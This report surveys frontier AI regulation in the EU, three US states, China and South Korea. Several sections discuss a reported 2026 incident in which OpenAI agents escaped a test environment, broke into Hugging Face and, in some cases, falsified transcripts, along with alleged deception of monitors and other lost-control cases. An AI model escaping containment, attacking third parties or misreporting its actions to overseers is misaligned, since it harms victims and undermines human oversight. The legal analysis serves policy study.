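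Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the Dublin researchers who grade training-data summaries, doubts that the harshest powers would prevent another incident. A provider could say it had fixed the problem, or shut down the model and use a different one. He suggests that the AI Office check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the promises they made in the Code, and specify which safeguards it might demand, such as no internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Such restrictions seem more practical than a recall because they would affect the laboratory where the incident began without affecting customers, although they could apply to unreleased models only if the Act covers those models.

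It is too early to judge the Office by its lack of fines. Christoph compares it to the first year of the Digital Services Act, when the Commission opened proceedings against X and several other platforms within months but fined none of them. He thinks the proceedings still led companies to take the law more seriously. However, the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

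American politics may also influence how far the Commission is willing to go, since most of the companies it would have to act against are American. The US government opposes international AI regulation because it fears the effect on innovation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and Donald Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". That opposition concerns a global agreement, which the EU is still seeking, and does not limit the Commission's powers under EU law. Virkkunen has said that enforcement will continue. Sending questions to OpenAI carries little political risk, though, and the Commission has not yet shown that it would withdraw an American company's main product from the European market over the US government's objections.

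## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three make the largest developers publish safety plans and report the most serious incidents, but none requires a regulator's approval before release. The laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack under older, more general laws.

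### How the three laws came about

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures such as the ability to shut a model down completely. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. To reduce opposition, legislators narrowed it further. According to the committee's later analysis, they dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025.

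New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version moved closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also dropped the audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits.

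### Who is covered and what they owe

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, so it would fall in the EU's upper tier but would not count as a frontier model under the state laws.

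A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table compares the duties of large developers with those of providers of systemic-risk models in the EU. It draws on *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

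| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, or designation |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office under the Code; public summary only if needed |
| Report on each new model | Published, with summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Sent to the AI Office under the Code |
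| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months | Same | Same | Part of the risk assessment, if the Act covers the model |
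| Outside checks | Company describes its use of third parties | Same | Annual independent audit | External evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | Yes, under general EU law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
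| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. The company must comply with it, so the attorney general can enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise, though the company can still word that promise loosely. California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject, whereas New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

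Illinois's auditors will check whether the developer has met these duties, including following its own framework. They may see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it. But the law does not require auditors to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with modest safety commitments could pass.

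New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of ownership and contact details and to help pay to administer the law. Either state can fine a developer $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model there without filing. This is a registration duty, and neither state can refuse a filing because it considers the model dangerous.

Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents. But in all three laws, the penalty clauses for these duties cover only large developers. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore conceal a critical incident without risking those fines, although other state laws might still apply.

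The fines are also small for the companies the laws do cover. A developer with revenue of $20 billion risks a fine of $1 million for a violation in California, compared with up to $600 million under the AI Act.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously and must update them every month on any investigation. An engineer without these duties who discovers a problem would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. In a California lawsuit, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

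### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws use the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
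4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

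This leaves out some events a regulator would want to know about. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though the thieves could later use the model for an attack. Signatories of the EU's Code would have to report the same theft within five days.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena concluded that month that California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois share, arguably did not cover the attack. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met every part of the category for deceptive models.

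**Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to complete its test, which could count as deceiving the company. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may have just used every available means of solving the task, and that nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception is now stronger, because some of the agents are known to have falsified transcripts. California also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That allegation is about OpenAI's models in general, so the state would still have to show that agents in this attack deceived OpenAI to get past its controls.

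**The exception for evaluations.** OpenAI could argue that it had invited the behaviour, because it was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off safety filters to do so. But the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking within a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think the condition that the exception does not apply is arguably met, and it is probably the easiest condition for the state to prove.

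**Increased catastrophic risk.** Under the law, the incident must demonstrate a higher *risk*, and two of the three kinds of conduct listed are unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control. The agents did both, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A similar attack on a hospital network or a payment system could do far more damage before anyone stopped it. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition because the attack caused little financial harm and no injuries, and fell far short of a disaster on the scale the law describes, but this reasoning gives too much weight to the actual damage.

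OpenAI could still reasonably reply that breaking into a model-sharing platform does not establish that the same agents could cause $1 billion in damage, and that it already knew its models were good at hacking. The state would have to show that the incident revealed something materially worse than what OpenAI already knew. The containment failure and the involvement of hundreds of agents are good evidence of that, but a court could rule for either side.

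Arnold and Llerena's conclusion was therefore sound in July, but the case for a duty to report has since become stronger. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. A court would also have to find that at least one of the models involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is likely but not publicly confirmed.

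From January, the wording on deadlines will make it harder for developers to justify a late report by citing doubt. California's 15 days start when the developer *discovers* a critical safety incident, so a company unsure whether one condition was met could say it had not yet discovered an incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains the same test.

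California requires an incident report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but starting on 1 January 2027, California must publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it has reviewed.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal bases on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules. SB 53 is not one of them, but the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, which lets the state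 rely on breaches of other laws, potentially including SB 53.

The older laws also let Bonta ask for more than SB 53 does. SB 53 provides for civil penalties but gives the attorney general no way to make a developer change how it tests models. In this suit, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them.

The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only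 27.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Incidents at competitors may show that the problem is difficult, but they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own controls, which will depend on exactly what the company promised. The gap between 80 and 27 incidents does not prove deception, because OpenAI may have had no duty to publish them all.

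The nuisance claim looks harder to win. Public nuisance involves interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, but this attack was on one company and reached five customer datasets. The state therefore stresses the danger to critical infrastructure and the wider public.

The two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, each face civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the total would be up to $265,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every misleading communication separately, as California courts have done in other cases. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing would probably matter more than either sum.

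### Models used only inside the company

The state laws are clearer than the AI Act about models that a company never releases. They define a frontier model by its training compute, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. If IM1, the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack, was trained with more than 10^26 operations, it was a frontier model under California law even if OpenAI had not placed it on the market.

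A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months. It can propose a different schedule, but New York and Illinois must agree to the change, while the developer only has to tell California. The public learns much less, because a developer publishes a report on a model only when it deploys the model, and making a model available to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

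Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has an incentive to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if a reporting duty depends on them and the law sets no minimum standard. The state laws reduce this problem by requiring a company to follow the procedure in its own framework. But the company chooses that procedure, so it could still commit to infrequent or superficial assessments.

They also criticise limits on sharing these summaries, which could contain the earliest signs of a danger to national security. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow this for incident reports but not for the internal-use summaries, and restrict access to officials with a specific need to know. These limits protect trade secrets, but the federal agencies best able to judge a risk might never learn of it.

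### Federal pre-emption and the bills in Congress

A federal law could override all three state laws, but no attempt to limit state AI regulation has done so yet. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not itself pre-empt state law, and that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court.

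California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois adds the condition that the federal rule include independent audits. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act might meet that condition, because the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Meanwhile, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits.

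Three stronger proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, a power no state regulator has under these laws, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so companies' own frameworks would remain important. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace disclosure with approval as the condition for releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, which could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

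### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure is a fairly light burden for developers. The largest ones already published safety frameworks before SB 53, and they can use a system card as the report on a new model. This helped the laws pass quickly, and Illinois enacted its version less than ten months after California. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a technology that many people consider economically and scientifically important.

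But the states will gather little evidence if developers can leave out events as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits will partly address this verification problem from 2028. Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law aligns only partly or vaguely with ten principles of AI governance, but this is weaker evidence because it depends on the framework chosen for the analysis.

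Voluntary disclosure has not worked well either. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of its health portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for a basic report to cover unexpected behaviour, dangerous new capabilities and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. If a quick report would interfere with stopping an incident, a company could first send a simple notice and give details later. Those details should include how hard the test environment was to escape, whether there were earlier warning signs and how long detection took. The extra burden would be modest, and the details would be much more useful to a regulator than the short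 statement the states now require. New York could make some of these changes without a new law, because its office may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical incident.

Requiring approval before release would give a regulator more power over models that reach customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. One of the models involved had just come out, and OpenAI never intended to release the other. To prevent such an attack, a regulator would need to know how a company tests its models and be able to intervene during testing.

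## China's approval before release and South Korea's compute rule

China checks chatbots and other generative AI services before they reach the public. A developer must test its training data and its model's answers against fixed pass marks, then file with the internet regulator. The regulator had accepted 1,245 services by the end of October 2026. The tests mainly cover prohibited content and do little to address the large-scale risks that concern the EU and the US states. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties only on the most powerful models and does not require approval before release. When the Act took effect, the government said no model yet met the conditions for those duties.

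### What a developer must do before launching in China

The basic duties are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase, but it plausibly covers any chatbot open to the public.

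The pass marks come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and which took effect on 1 November 2025. The agency classes it as recommended, not mandatory, but the standard's stated purpose is to support filing, so a developer that ignored it would have trouble getting its model approved.

A company in China that has trained a language model and wants to launch a chatbot must first check its data sources. For each website or dataset, it checks a random sample before collecting anything and another sample afterwards. It must drop the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard lists 29 kinds of such content, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, pornography, discrimination, invasion of privacy and infringement of intellectual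 property. A pirate library should therefore fail this check.

The company must also show that it was allowed to use the data. It needs contracts for data it bought, consent or another legal basis for personal information, and records of what it collected from the web. It may not collect pages whose owners forbid this through robots.txt. An assessor checks 100 randomly chosen items, and the company fails if even one is a forbidden page. If 1% of the company's pages came from sites that had refused, the assessor would find at least one about 63% of the time. If the share were 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%.

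The company then filters all its data and tests both the data and the model.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of prohibited content |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of all data of each type | 98% free of prohibited content |
| People check the model's answers, and software does the same | 1,000 questions each | 90% of answers acceptable |
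| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The pass marks for the combined data are stricter than the limit for each source. If every source contained 4.9% prohibited content, all of them would be allowed, but the combined data would fail unless the developer filtered it. A developer with 10 billion web pages could still pass the software check if 200 million of them contained prohibited content.

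The questions for the answer test must cover 31 risks, which are the 29 kinds of content plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and beliefs, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The answers must also be acceptable to the authorities, which makes these tests a tool of censorship as well as safety.

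The pass marks are much more definite than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets each company set its own limits on risk. But they are easier to meet formally than they look, because the company can write the test questions itself. The American think tank CSET, in introducing its translation of the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

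### Is filing the same as approval?

Filing works much like a licence in practice, though formally it is not one, and the Measures deal with administrative permits in a separate article. The company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and waits for the national office to complete the filing. In Beijing the average wait had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation, and can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

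The number of filings has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 completed filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026, based on the latest total in a notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign companies also file. A headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports a completed filing that extends Apple Intelligence to iPads and laptops.

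Companies that build on a filed model follow a simpler procedure, registering their application with the local office. They had registered 955 applications by the end of October. If the Lyon company built its screening tool on a filed model and sold it to the Chinese public, it would probably need only this registration. If it used Nemotron and nobody had filed that model, it would presumably have to go through the full procedure and account for training data that NVIDIA had collected.

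China's approval process may be weak on updates, because most of them probably do not lead to a new check by the regulator. The standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update. But the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October, when more than 1,100 services were already on the register, and developers update their models far more often than that.

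Many products also break the rules after launch or never follow them. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is over six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October.

### Open weights, business use and unreleased models

The Measures regulate services, not models. A company that only publishes its model's weights does not generate content for anyone, so it probably does not have to file. Anyone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot must file. On this reading, DeepSeek can release weights for download without a filing but needs one to release a public chatbot based on them. This approach avoids the EU's difficulty of deciding when an open release counts as commercial, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking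 the weights before people download them.

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An employer could run a model on its own servers to sort job applications without filing with regulators. The exemption is less clear for companies that sell access to other businesses. The definition of a provider includes companies that supply their service through an API, so an API open to anyone who signs up is covered. A private contract with one bank for its internal use probably is not covered, although the Measures do not settle this.

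A business supplier may still have to file its algorithm under separate 2023 rules on synthetic content. Those rules cover both the company that runs a service capable of influencing public opinion and the companies that provide technical support for it (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

The exemption also covers models still in testing. IM1, the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, would not have needed a filing under the Measures, because OpenAI had not offered it to the public. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang say the Measures address the risks of public-facing services, particularly the safety of their content. None of the 31 risks in the standard specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks by a model or loss of control. The general categories for national security and illegal content would cover some dangerous answers, such as instructions for an attack,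 but they do not require anyone to measure a model's capabilities.

### What the planned Chinese law would add

China still has no single national law on AI (财新网, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026) gives the fullest account. The government also plans safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, with transition periods for companies and regulatory sandboxes where they can test products under supervision.

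Life-cycle standards could close the largest gap in the current system if they covered training and internal testing. Wang also said the government would encourage developers to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Article 14 of the Measures requires them to report illegal content and illegal use, but not a model that escapes from a test environment. Wang did not announce a threshold, a deadline or a penalty, so the plan cannot yet be compared with the EU's duty to report serious incidents.

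The law may also take some time. The national legislature's 2026 plan lists it only as a project for research and drafting, to be considered when circumstances allow, according to 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends this slow approach in 法治日报's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He argues that separate rules for particular problems can be more precise, and that a broad law risks becoming a set of vague principles. But he wants legislators eventually to move filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, which would give them more authority.

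The legal rank of the rules already matters for copyright. China's copyright law has no specific provision on AI training. The lawyer Zeng Lin, quoted in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), says courts can use the Measures to decide how much care a developer should have taken, but not as a direct basis for finding infringement. A Chinese songwriter with a complaint like GEMA's would therefore have to rely on general copyright law, and a completed filing would not settle the case for either side.

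On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft guidance that supports the lawful use of data for training and encourages companies to pay for it, according to 高 (2026), *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*. This gives authors no right to payment, but it goes further than the EU's opt-out, which leaves payment entirely to negotiation.

### South Korea's compute rule

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 (植德律师事务所, *人工智能月刊*, January 2026). This general law promotes the AI industry and regulates "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, hiring and lending. Its closest counterpart to the EU's systemic-risk duties is Article 32, which applies to AI systems above a compute threshold set by government decree.

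South Korea's threshold is 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same as in the US state laws and ten times the EU's. The decree's criteria also include how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people, so exceeding the threshold does not by itself bring a system under the rule.

A company whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It does not have to wait for the ministry's approval before release.

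When the Act took effect, the ministry held that no model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions. Outsiders could hardly check this, because few leading developers publish their training compute. The ministry's claim may no longer be true, since developers have released much more capable models during 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. If the ministry still finds that no model qualifies, South Korea's strictest safety duties will apply to nobody, and the extra conditions will matter more than the compute threshold.

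The penalties are also light, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry can fine a company for neglecting its safety duties only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027, which gives companies time to learn the rules. A fine of this size would hardly influence a developer that spends billions on computing, and the order and the bad publicity would probably matter more.

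### How the two compare with disclosure after release

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Security assessment and filing for public services | No approval |
| Information for users | Suitable uses, limitations and a summary of the models; the filed model's name and number; labels on generated content | Notice that a product uses generative or high-impact AI; labels on generated content |
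| Information for regulators | Data sources, labelling rules and how the algorithm works, on request | Results of safety work on systems above the threshold |
| Copyright in training data | No infringement; respect for robots.txt; a person in charge and a complaints channel | No specific duty; general copyright law applies |
| Large-scale risk | Little beyond general security and content rules | Risk assessment and incident monitoring above the threshold |

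Neither country requires a public summary of training data like the EU's. A Chinese user can see which filed model an app uses, but not how that model scored in the tests. A Korean user learns mainly that a product uses AI. The Chinese regulator can learn a great deal about a model's data, but an author trying to find out whether a developer used her book would learn more from the EU's summaries, thin as they are.

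In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, the United States and Asia. They found no real-time monitoring of whether training data complies with copyright, and concluded that copyright enforcement is entirely reactive. Their list of documents does not include China's 2025 standard, which is a partial exception because it calls for checks on crawled data before launch.

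China's tests suit problems that a regulator can find by questioning a finished model, but not incidents that occur while a company is still testing it. The Korean Act's life-cycle duties could reach that stage, but the Act defines an AI developer as someone who both develops and provides AI. A company that tested a model like IM1 and never offered it to anyone could therefore argue that the Act does not cover it, as it could under EU law.
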